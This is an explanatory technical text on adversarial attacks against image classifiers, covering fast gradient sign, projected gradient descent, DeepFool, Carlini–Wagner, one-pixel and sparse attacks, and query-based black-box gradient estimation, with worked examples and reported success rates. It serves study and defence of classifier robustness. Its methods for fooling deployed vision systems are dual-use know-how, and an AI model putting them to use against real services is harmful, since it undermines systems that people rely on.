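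|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | −0.90 | −0.031 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −3 | +1.35 | +0.031 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.5 | −0.68 | −0.031 | 0.769 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −1 | +0.45 | +0.031 | 0.431 |

The sizes of the weights add up to 7.5, so the score falls by 7.5 × 8/255, or about 0.235. The new score is −0.035, the probability of "goldfish" is 0.49, and the label changes to "tench". This works only because the picture started very close to the boundary. With a starting score of 1, the attacker would need to move every pixel by 34 grey levels, because small changes to only four pixels don't add up to much.

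The panda photograph had far more values to add up. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. When shown the pattern of signs as a separate picture, the network labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so Goodfellow and colleagues had not blended in a faint picture of a gibbon. The attack only pushed the picture away from "panda", so they had not chosen the new label either.

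In its panda example, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* sets ε, the most that any pixel value can change, to 0.007. It equates this with the smallest step of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's input scale. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that step is about 0.004. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the researchers added the perturbation to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and it was too small to alter the 8-bit picture. If so, saving the altered panda as an ordinary 8-bit image file would have removed the perturbation.

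To aim at a chosen label $t$, the attacker puts that label into the loss and reverses the sign, so that the step lowers the loss for the target:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big).$$

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions. In the four-pixel example they are the same attack, because a step away from "goldfish" can only lead towards "tench". With 1,000 classes they differ, and the targeted version rarely works. On Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, Carlini and Wagner reached a randomly chosen label with a single step on only 2% of photographs, even after trying many values of ε for each.

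A larger ε doesn't necessarily make the model misclassify the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found in *DeepFool* that on some datasets, even a very large ε left some images correctly labelled. The gradient describes the loss only near the original photograph, so a long step can overshoot the region where the label is wrong.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent takes a short step, recalculates the gradient at the new picture, and repeats. The update is

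$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $t$ now counts the steps. The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which here means clipping each value back into the permitted range. If a step takes colour value $i$ to $z_i$, the clipped value is

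$$\min\big(1,\; x_i+\varepsilon,\; \max(0,\; x_i-\varepsilon,\; z_i)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the value in the original photograph. With a budget of 8 grey levels, a red value that started at 250 may end anywhere from 242 to 255. The budget alone would allow 258, but no image file can store it.

In the four-pixel example, eight steps of one grey level lead to the same picture as one step of eight, because the signs of the slopes are the same at every step. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that a deep network's slopes change as the picture changes.

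Wang and colleagues measured how much repeating the step helps against ResNet-50. At a budget of 16/255, a single step made the network misclassify 49.2% of their 1,000 photographs. Ten steps of 1.6 grey levels each raised that to 99.6%, with ten times the computation. These figures apply to the model used to calculate the perturbation. On other models, a single step can succeed more often than ten.

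Carlini and Wagner got a much better result from a single step when they accepted any wrong label, succeeding on all 1,000 of their photographs with an average change of about one grey level. But they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each photograph and counted the easiest of 100 randomly chosen wrong labels, whereas Wang and colleagues used an ε of 16 grey levels for every photograph. Their model, Inception v3, may also be easier to fool than Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50. Still, the difference in results suggests that many of the failures on ResNet-50 came from a step that was too long.

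The version of projected gradient descent in *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of ready-made attacks, has four main settings: the budget, the step size, the number of steps, and whether to start from a random point. The step size and the number of steps together limit how far each pixel value can move. Ten steps of 1.6 grey levels can move a value by at most 16, so no value was clipped to the budget in the ResNet-50 test. A value whose slope changed sign halfway would have ended up well inside the limit. With longer steps, values reach the edge of the budget sooner, which leaves more steps to correct their direction, but very long steps bring back the problem of overshooting.

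The random start adds a different amount, drawn evenly from −ε to +ε, to each colour value before the first step:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon).$$

Starting from several random points helps the attacker in case the search that begins at the original photograph ends on a minor peak of the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by using 100,000 random ones around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps, and the final values for each image were close together, with no outliers. The resulting perturbations, however, were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the loss dipped along the line from one to another.

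There are thus many separate peaks of similar height, and an attacker can expect to do nearly as well from one starting point as from a thousand. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks. They acknowledged that an isolated higher peak could exist and that their method would probably miss it. Their test images were small, so the result may not fully carry over to an ImageNet photograph.

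For a chosen target, the attacker again swaps in the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a brain-imaging study, used this version to push photographs towards "gibbon" on a network called VGG19. Repeating the step matters even more here than in the untargeted case. On Inception v3, one step reached a random target 2% of the time, while Carlini and Wagner succeeded on 99% of photographs with repeated steps of about one grey level. They succeeded on 98% when they aimed at the hardest of the labels they tried. The average change was about 2.6 grey levels for a random target and 7.7 for the hardest. Wang and colleagues tested nine more elaborate methods on ResNet-50 with 300 steps. Four reached the assigned target on every photograph, and the weakest did so on 34.3%. All nine add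 refinements meant to help the perturbation work on other models, and these can reduce success on the model being attacked.

### Looking for the smallest change

A fixed budget of 16 grey levels may be far more than the goldfish photograph requires. An attacker who wants the least visible perturbation can turn the problem around and minimise its size, on condition that the label changes:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t, \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1.$$

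The condition on the label is hard for gradient-based methods to handle, because the label changes abruptly at a boundary and so provides no slope to follow. The methods below avoid this problem in different ways.

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with the loss for the target label and minimised a weighted sum:

$$c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta,\, t).$$

A large constant $c$ keeps the picture close to the original but may leave the label unchanged, while a small one gives priority to the label and produces a bigger perturbation than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem repeatedly for different values of $c$, looking for the smallest perturbation that still produced the target. For each value, they used a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. L-BFGS is a general-purpose algorithm that estimates how a function curves from a series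 of its gradients. The method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex (shaped like a single bowl), but a network's loss isn't, so the result is an approximation. Because the formula includes a specific target, an attacker who will accept any wrong label has to try several targets and keep the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, works with the geometry directly. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is flat, and the shortest way to it is a straight line at right angles:

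$$\delta = -\frac{s}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

For the four-pixel picture, DeepFool gives changes of about −6.3, +9.4, −4.7 and +3.1 grey levels, with an L2 length of 12.7. The smallest sign step that reaches the boundary changes every pixel by 6.8 grey levels and has an L2 length of 13.6. DeepFool's perturbation is smaller in L2 because it puts more of the change where the weights are large. But its largest change, 9.4 grey levels, exceeds the L∞ budget of 8, while the sign step stays within it.

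A real network has curved boundaries and many classes. DeepFool treats each class score as linear around the current picture and estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class $k$ as

$$\frac{|z_k - z_g|}{\|\nabla z_k - \nabla z_g\|_2},$$

where $g$ is the original label, here "goldfish". It moves the picture to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recalculates the scores and gradients there, and repeats until the label changes.

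The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. In the earlier made-up example, the scores were 5 for goldfish, 3 for tench and 1 for great white shark. If the gap of 2 between goldfish and tench closes at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, that boundary is 2/4 = 0.5 away. If the gap of 4 between goldfish and shark closes at a rate of 10, that boundary is 4/10 = 0.4 away, so DeepFool moves the image towards the shark boundary.

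The process tends to stop exactly on a boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarged the final perturbation by 2% to push the picture across. The process usually took fewer than three rounds. They also derived a version for L∞, in which every pixel value changes by the same amount. For a linear classifier, this version is the fast gradient sign method with the step length calculated for each picture instead of fixed in advance.

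The published algorithm doesn't let an attacker choose the new label, because the nearest boundary determines it. An attacker could instead move the image towards a particular boundary, but the image would often cross others on the way.

On GoogLeNet, the L2 length of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.0019 times that of the photograph, compared with 0.047 times for the fast gradient sign method. Part of that 25-fold gap comes from how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set up the comparison. They gave the sign method a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and measured the result in L2, which that method isn't designed to keep small. When measured in L∞ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were about two to three times smaller than the sign method's.

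### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum of 2013 but changed almost everything else in it. For a target $t$, their L2 attack minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $x'$ is the altered picture. The constant $c$ now multiplies the part that concerns the label, so a larger $c$ gives the label more weight, the reverse of the 2013 formula.

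The second part is a margin, the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. With the scores of 5, 3 and 1 and "tench" as the target, it starts at 5 − 3 = 2 and reaches zero when tench's score equals goldfish's. If κ is 0, the term stays at zero however far tench's score rises above that, and only the distance is left to reduce. If κ is 1, the term keeps falling until tench leads by 1. A higher κ therefore gives a more confident mistake but requires a larger perturbation.

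Carlini and Wagner chose this margin after testing seven possible terms on MNIST. An alternative based on the target's probability reached a random target in only 55% of cases, compared with 100% for the margin. Near the original image, the probability of a wrong class is almost zero and hardly changes when the pixels change slightly, so $c$, the weight on the term, has to be enormous for the search to make progress. Near the boundary, the probability rises steeply, and the same $c$ is so large that the term overwhelms the distance. The scores used in the margin change much more evenly between the original image and the boundary, so one value of $c$ can work for the whole search.

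The attack also avoids clipping. Instead of changing the pixel values directly, it changes a new variable $v_i$ for each one and computes

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(v_i) + 1\big).$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so $x'_i$ lies between 0 and 1 for any $v_i$ and never needs clipping. Sudden clipping can disrupt algorithms that build up momentum from earlier steps, so avoiding it allows the attacker to use Adam, a standard training algorithm of this kind.

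Carlini and Wagner set the remaining value, $c$, to the smallest at which the attack succeeds. They looked for it with a modified binary search, which repeatedly halves the range still in question. When $c$ was below 0.1 on MNIST, the attack rarely worked, and above 1 it always worked but produced larger changes than necessary. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful $c$ gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% it was within 30%. The search can take a lot of computation. In their comparison of the seven terms, they tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient calculations for one image, although 1,000 steps per value would usually have given nearly the same result.

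Carlini and Wagner had to modify the method again for L∞, because that norm measures only the largest change to the image. When the search reduces that change, another becomes the largest, and the search can alternate between them without making progress. They therefore penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time the attack succeeded with all changes below it.

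Perturbations this small can be lost when the image is saved, because an image file stores only whole grey levels. In a photograph whose colour values are typically around 128, DeepFool's average perturbation of 0.0019 would typically change a value by a quarter of a grey level, and rounding would remove most of the perturbation. Rounding can undo the attack in the four-pixel example. Without the extra 2%, DeepFool's picture rounds to values of 121, 60, 199 and 105, which give a score of +0.002, so the classifier still labels it "goldfish". With the extra 2%, the second value rounds to 61 and the label changes.

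Carlini and Wagner noted that earlier work had largely ignored the effect of rounding colour values to whole grey levels. They rounded their own altered pictures, and when one no longer fooled the model, they tried to restore the effect by changing one colour value at a time. They counted only the pictures that still fooled the model after this process. On Inception v3, when any wrong label counted as a success, the perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.32, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing about 6,700 of the picture's 268,203 colour values by one grey level each would produce a perturbation of that length.

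They also write that their L∞ attack could give a photograph any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of at most one grey level. But their average changes were larger, about 1.5 grey levels for a random target label and 2.6 for the hardest, so the claim can hold only for the easier cases.

The margin also made the attack work against defensive distillation, a training method then thought to block adversarial examples. Distillation makes the network's scores so large that the softmax function returns almost exactly 0 or 1. The gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero, so L-BFGS, DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method fail. Carlini and Wagner still found a perturbation for every image they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the margin is computed from the scores themselves, whose gradients remained usable.

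### Cost, size and reliability

The figures in the table come from several tests, so only those for the same network are comparable. The ResNet-50 results are from Wang and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 results are from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and the Inception v3 results are from Carlini and Wagner.

| Method | Cost | Size of the perturbation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 gradient | Fills the L∞ budget | 49.2% on ResNet-50 at 16/255; 2% for a random target on Inception v3 |
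| Repeated sign steps, no random start | 10 gradients on ResNet-50 | Stays within the L∞ budget | 99.6% on ResNet-50 at 16/255; 99% for a random target on Inception v3 |
| L-BFGS | Over 50 seconds per CIFAR-10 image | 0.024 of the image's L2 length | Worked on every image Szegedy and colleagues tried |
| DeepFool | 1.1 seconds per CIFAR-10 image | 0.023 of the image's L2 length; L2 of 0.91 on Inception v3 | 100% on Inception v3, but no choice of target |
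| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | Typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks | L2 of 0.32 on Inception v3 | 100% on Inception v3, including the hardest target |

The slowest attack Carlini and Wagner ran took at most a few minutes per image, so computing time would hardly stop someone with a single goldfish photograph. It matters much more to researchers who test thousands of photographs or calculate new perturbations at every stage of adversarial training.

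Later attacks get most of the precision with much less computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per image. It scored each attack by how closely its perturbations matched the smallest found by any of the attacks, with 100% for a perfect match. On five CIFAR-10 networks, the best L2 attack, DDN, scored 92.9%. The better of two DeepFool implementations scored 40.6%, although it changed the label on 98.6% of images and ran in less than a tenth of the time. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses a boundary and doesn't then search for a smaller perturbation. Its results now seem further from the minimum than Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues believed, at least on these networks, four of which had some form of defence.

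The Carlini–Wagner attack in its L∞ version scored only 62.5%, about the same as the fast gradient sign method with a search over ε. The limit on computation lowered its score considerably, because Cinà and colleagues had to fit its whole search for $c$ into much less computation than its usual settings require. Even in the original tests, it didn't always find the smallest L∞ change. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target, it needed an average change of 0.0092, while repeated sign steps needed 0.0078.

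The best L∞ results on CIFAR-10 came from two forms of APGD, a projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and is part of the AutoAttack test suite. They scored 97.6% and 97.5%, compared with 94.6% for the best version with simple repeated steps. APGD works within a fixed limit on the size of the change, so Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest successful change by lowering that limit until the attack failed. No attack that ranked first in any norm used a fixed step size.

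The choice of software mattered more than many of these refinements. When Cinà and colleagues tested APGD on ImageNet in L∞, it scored 97% with the AdvLib library and 39.1% with the original code. The original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used a loss based on differences between the model's class scores, much like Carlini and Wagner's margin.

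## How few pixels need to change?

The attacks described so far mostly change nearly every colour value a little. An attacker can instead change a few pixels a lot. In the four-pixel example of the last section, the weights were 2, −3, 1.5 and −1, and the attacker had to bring a score of 0.20 down to zero. This takes a change of 6.8 grey levels per pixel if all four are changed, or about 27 in total. It takes 17 if only the second pixel is changed, since its weight is furthest from zero. The total is smaller, but the largest single change is two and a half times as big.

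Changing a few pixels by a large amount is easier to see than changing every pixel slightly. A shift of 8 grey levels across the whole goldfish photograph looks at most like faint grain. A single pixel that jumps by 130 levels covers only 0.002% of the photograph, but it can stand out as a bright or dark dot against smooth water. An L0 budget doesn't prevent this, because it limits how many pixels change, not how much each one changes.

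### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, set the L0 budget to its minimum. For a target label $t$, they looked for the perturbation that solves

$$\text{maximise } p_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_0 \le 1,$$

where the norm counts pixels, and the one altered pixel may take any colour. They used no gradients. Their method, differential evolution, keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to make new ones. Each candidate here is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. To test a candidate, the attacker needs only the probabilities that the network outputs.

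The search starts with 400 candidates at random positions, with random colours centred on mid-grey. In each generation, the algorithm makes 400 new candidates, called children. It builds each child from three existing candidates $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, picked at random:

$$\text{child} = r_1 + 0.5\,(r_2 - r_3).$$

For example, suppose the three candidates are (10, 12, 200, 40, 30), (20, 14, 250, 90, 10) and (16, 10, 210, 50, 50). Half the difference between the second and the third is (2, 2, 20, 20, −20). Adding this to the first gives the child (12, 14, 220, 60, 10), a slightly brighter red pixel a little further right and down. The paper's formula has a plus sign inside the bracket where differential evolution uses a minus sign. This is presumably a misprint, because adding would keep pushing positions and colours towards their upper limits.

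The algorithm then compares each child with the parent in the same place in the population and keeps whichever gives the target label the higher probability. A child doesn't have to beat the best candidate overall, so the population can explore several parts of the picture at once. The search takes smaller steps as the differences between candidates shrink.

The search runs for at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 tests of the network. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, it stopped early once the probability of the target label passed 50%. On ImageNet, where any wrong label counted as a success, the algorithm lowered the probability of the correct label and stopped when it fell below 5%. To change more pixels, the attacker makes each candidate longer. A three-pixel candidate has 15 numbers, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), and a five-pixel one has 25.

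### What the success rates count

The abstract reports that changing one pixel was enough to cause misclassification for 68.36% of CIFAR-10 images. That figure is the average for three convolutional networks, AllConv, Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. It also depends on two choices.

Su and colleagues attacked each image nine times, once for each wrong label, and counted a success if any attempt worked. An attacker who needs one particular label succeeds much less often, about 17% to 23% of the time. If the nine attempts were independent, a 20% chance each time would give at least one success on about 87% of images. The real figure is lower, which suggests that successes cluster on images that are easy to attack.

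Second, the images came from a version of CIFAR-10 distributed by the competition site Kaggle, in which many pictures are blurred, rotated or contain bad pixels. The test also included images that the networks already misclassified. When Su and colleagues repeated the test on the original CIFAR-10 with only correctly classified images, the rates fell by half or more.

| One-pixel test | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
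|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, at least one wrong label | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, a chosen wrong label | 19.8% | 23.2% | 17.1% |
| Original CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |
| Original CIFAR-10, a chosen wrong label | 3.6% | 4.9% | 6.0% |

The third row is the fairest estimate for an ordinary small picture. The last row may be a little low, because those searches used only 300 candidates and 50 generations to save time. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) quotes different figures, a success rate of 70.97% and an average confidence of 97.47%, probably from an earlier version of the paper.

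Changing three pixels made AllConv misclassify 86.5% of the Kaggle images, and 40.6% of attempts to make it give a chosen wrong label succeeded. With five pixels, the rates were 86.3% and 44.0%. The five-pixel results are attributed to AllConv in the text but to NiN in the table's caption, so comparing them with the three-pixel results may not show the effect of two extra pixels.

Even a random search, which tried random pixels in random colours, fooled AllConv on 49.7% of the Kaggle images and NiN on 41.7%, but VGG16 on only 15.6%. Differential evolution was clearly better, though it is hard to tell by how much, because the paper describes the random search as 100 tries per image but then says that both methods had 80,000 evaluations.

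Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that adversarial examples arise because many small changes accumulate. Su and colleagues argued that this accumulation might not be needed to explain them. On NiN, the successful one-pixel changes averaged 133 grey levels per colour, or about 400 in total. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels each adds up to 24,576, about sixty times as much, so accumulation can't be the only cause of misclassification. But 133 grey levels isn't a small change to a pixel, so the result doesn't rule out accumulation as the explanation when every change is small.

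### One pixel in a larger photograph

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so one pixel is about 0.1% of its 1,024 pixels. The same share of the goldfish photograph, which has 50,176 pixels, is 49 pixels, or a 7-by-7 block. An animal's eye may be only one or two pixels across in a CIFAR-10 image, so changing a single pixel can alter a recognisable part of the object. In the larger photograph, an eye covers many pixels, and changing one leaves the network far more unaltered detail to work from.

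Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet by changing one pixel in each of 150 ImageNet photographs, resized to 227 by 227 pixels, and succeeded on 16.04% of them. AlexNet got about 43% of the unaltered photographs wrong, so its existing mistakes can't have counted as automatic successes. Its average confidence in the wrong label after an attack was only 22.9%. The altered pixels changed by an average of 158 grey levels per colour, yet they are hard to find in the published examples, where the researchers circled them in red. A strong change to one pixel may therefore escape notice in a large, detailed photograph, although a viewer could spot it by zooming in.

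The ImageNet search had the same number of tests as the CIFAR-10 search but about 50 times as many positions to cover, so a better search might have succeeded more often. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) gives some evidence against this. It reran differential evolution on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and succeeded on 15.4% with AlexNet, 11.1% with VGG-16 and 7.1% with Inception v3. A different search algorithm reached 15.0%, 11.0% and 7.5%. Since the two algorithms had such similar success rates, both may be near the limit of what changing one pixel can do, at least within the 10,000 to 40,000 tests allowed.

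An attacker who has downloaded the model could also test every one-pixel change in which the red, green and blue values are each either 0 or 255. That allows eight colours at each of the goldfish photograph's 50,176 pixels, or 401,408 candidates, which a computer can test in full. None of these experiments used ResNet-50, but if it behaves like the other ImageNet networks, changing one pixel would probably not be enough to make it misclassify the goldfish.

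Later research hasn't filled this gap. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies, most of which used small images and convolutional networks. None had measured whether cutting the picture into patches helps protect a vision transformer. The studies' success rates aren't comparable because their datasets, networks and goals differ. Much of the recent progress is in speed. In *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) built a tool that writes small programs to generate candidate pixel changes, so the attacker needs far fewer tests. The programs also work on other classifiers, whereas earlier one-pixel attacks had to start again for every classifier and picture.

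### Searching around the pixels that matter

An attacker who may change more than one pixel can build up the perturbation gradually. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) first made extreme changes to randomly chosen pixels. On CIFAR-10, with the strongest setting, altering a single pixel changed the label for almost 80% of the pixels they tried. But these changes could push a pixel's value far outside the range an image file can store, so they don't correspond to real pictures.

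Their second method, a greedy local search, keeps every value within the permitted range. It begins with a random tenth of the pixel positions. The attacker temporarily makes a strong change to each of these pixels in turn and notes how far the probability of the correct label falls. The attacker then multiplies the colour values of the five most damaging pixels by 1.5. These values have already had an average subtracted, so the multiplication moves them away from the average. A value that would pass the upper limit wraps round to the lower end of the range, so a very bright pixel can turn dark.

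If the label hasn't changed, the next round tests only pixels in small squares, about 10 pixels wide, around the five just altered. The search is based on the assumption that the neighbours of an influential pixel are often influential too. It does not change an altered pixel again for the next 30 rounds. If the label still hasn't changed after 150 rounds, the search stops, having changed at most 750 pixels.

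On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error rate of a NiN network from 11.65% to 97.63%, and successful attacks changed an average of 3.75% of the pixels, or about 38. Successful attacks on a VGG network changed about 32. On ImageNet, the share was only 0.40% to 0.55%, or 200 to 276 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. The error rates include photographs that the network got wrong before the attack. On ImageNet, a 19-layer VGG network already had an error rate of 46.40%, which rose to 72.07%, so the attack fooled it on only about 48% of the photographs it had first labelled correctly.

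Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also compared the chosen pixels with the gradient, which the search never uses. The 10% of pixels with the steepest gradients contained more than 23% of the pixels the search changed, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The search thus found some of the pixels that an attacker with the gradient could identify directly.

### Choosing the pixels with the gradient

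Counting altered pixels is awkward for gradient methods, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 however small the change is. Many sparse attacks therefore limit the L1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes. For a linear score with weights $w_i$ and a total budget $B$, the largest possible movement is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_1 \le B} w \cdot \delta = B \max_i |w_i|.$$

The attacker does this by applying the entire allowed change to the value with the largest weight, as in the four-pixel example. In a real picture, that value soon reaches 0 or 255, and the attacker has to apply the rest of the change to other values.

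SLIDE, a method that Tramèr and Boneh introduced in 2019, applies this idea to deep networks. At each step, it calculates the gradient and ignores any value that would have to move past its limit. It then selects the 1% of values with the steepest slopes, about 1,505 in the goldfish photograph, and moves each by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. A value selected at many steps can therefore change by a large amount.

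When the total change exceeds the budget, SLIDE shrinks every change by the same amount, and any change smaller than that amount becomes zero. Suppose three values have changed by 30, 10 and 4 grey levels and the budget is 30. Subtracting 5 from each leaves 25, 5 and 0. Because this step removes the smallest changes, L1 attacks tend to alter few values.

A few changed pixels can still be conspicuous. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that limits each pixel's change according to how much the nearby colours vary, so that larger changes fall on textured areas such as scales or gravel, where they are harder to see.

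### Does the change have to be concentrated?

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They kept the total budget fixed and capped the change to any one colour value, with caps from 64 grey levels down to 2. The total budget was 5,100 grey levels for ImageNet photographs and 1,020 for CIFAR images, or 20 and 4 on the scale from 0 to 1. The ImageNet budget is less than half a percent of the total change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows across the goldfish photograph.

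The researchers used three attacks: SLIDE, an L1 version of APGD, and FMN-L1, which looks for the smallest successful L1 change. They ran each attack against six ordinary networks and counted only images the network had classified correctly before the attack. The table gives results for three of the networks. The cap is the tightest one tested that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success.

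| Network and dataset | Attack | Success without a cap | Cap in grey levels | Success with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | APGD-L1 | 96.0% | 16 | 92.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SLIDE | 90.8% | 32 | 88.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | FMN-L1 | 96.0% | 16 | 92.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | APGD-L1 | 89.0% | 4 | 85.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SLIDE | 86.3% | 8 | 83.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | FMN-L1 | 89.7% | 8 | 88.8% |
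| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | APGD-L1 | 63.5% | 4 | 67.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SLIDE | 71.1% | 8 | 68.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | FMN-L1 | 76.0% | 16 | 74.0% |

The other three networks, which classify CIFAR images, gave similar results. No attack on any of the six networks needed a cap above 32 grey levels. On ResNet-50, the network in the running example, APGD-L1 lost only four percentage points when no value could change by more than 4 grey levels.

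On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, APGD-L1 appeared stronger with the same cap, reaching a success rate of 78.75% at 32 levels. Every capped perturbation is also available to the uncapped attack, so the uncapped search had missed some that work. Its success rate is therefore a poor baseline, and keeping 95% of it means less than it seems to.

A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues took the photographs on which the capped APGD-L1 had fooled ResNet-50 and ran the uncapped attack again with the same total change. The median largest change was 117 grey levels without the cap and 4 with it. They also estimated how many values carry most of the perturbation:

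$$S = \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}.$$

If a perturbation changes $k$ values equally, $S$ is exactly $k$. The median $S$ rose from 215 without the cap to 1,770 with it, which is still only about 1.2% of the photograph's colour values. The linear formula suggests why the attacker loses so little by spreading the change: the thousand steepest slopes may be nearly as steep as the steepest one.

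The attacker has to apply the cap during the search. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16 levels, FMN-L1 succeeded on 91.9% of images with the cap applied from the start. When the researchers ran the attack without the cap and trimmed the large changes afterwards, it succeeded on 3.8%, because trimming removes part of the perturbation without moving it to other pixels.

Spreading the change also made the altered photographs more similar to the originals by two computer measures of perceived difference. One of them, LPIPS, fell by about 68% for APGD-L1 on ResNet-50. The test didn't include human viewers, so we don't know how many people would have noticed the changes in either version.

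Concentrating the change in fewer pixels mattered more for XCiT-S12, a transformer adversarially trained against small changes to all pixels. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even the loosest cap on the change to each pixel, 64 grey levels, reduced APGD-L1's success by more than 5%. The training may have blocked many of the small changes that the attack would otherwise have used. SLIDE kept its success with a cap of 64 levels on CIFAR-10 and with a cap of only 4 on ImageNet.

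## How can a perturbation be found from the system's answers alone?

The owner of a private classifier doesn't publish its parameters, so an attacker can't calculate its gradient. Like the one-pixel attack, the attacks below use only the system's answers, but they spread the perturbation over the whole photograph. They require queries, and each query consists of submitting one picture and reading one answer.

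### What an answer reveals

Services differ in how much they return. Some give a probability for every class. Others, such as Google Cloud Vision, gave scores for only the top few labels, and apps such as Google Photos attached labels with no scores (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, 2018).

Suppose an attacker brightens part of the goldfish photograph and the probability of "goldfish" falls from 0.870 to 0.869. The attacker learns that the change helped. If the service returns only a label, the answer is "goldfish" both times, and the attacker learns almost nothing. Attacks that use scores can therefore start from the original photograph, while attacks that use only labels usually start from a picture the model already gets wrong and search near the decision boundary.

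### Estimating the gradient from scores

The most direct method is to measure each slope separately. The attacker raises one colour value by a small amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+h e_i) - L(x-h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is a picture with a 1 at value $i$ and zeros elsewhere. This is called a finite difference. It takes two queries per value, or 301,056 for the goldfish photograph, and that buys only one gradient. Ten steps of projected gradient descent would take about three million.

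In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did the same calculation for the larger images that Inception v3 takes and got 536,406 queries. Their attack avoids most of these queries by measuring a small batch of values, changing them right away, and then moving on to the next batch, starting with the more important pixels.

Ilyas and colleagues measured slopes along random directions instead. The attacker fills a list $u_i$ with random noise, one number for each colour value, and submits the photograph with a little of this noise added and then with the same noise subtracted. If $P$ is the probability of the target label, the estimate from $m$ such pairs is

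$$g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\big[P(x+\sigma u_i) - P(x-\sigma u_i)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. A direction that raises the probability counts positively in the sum, and one that lowers it counts negatively. The attacker then takes an ordinary sign step along $g$ and clips the result to the budget.

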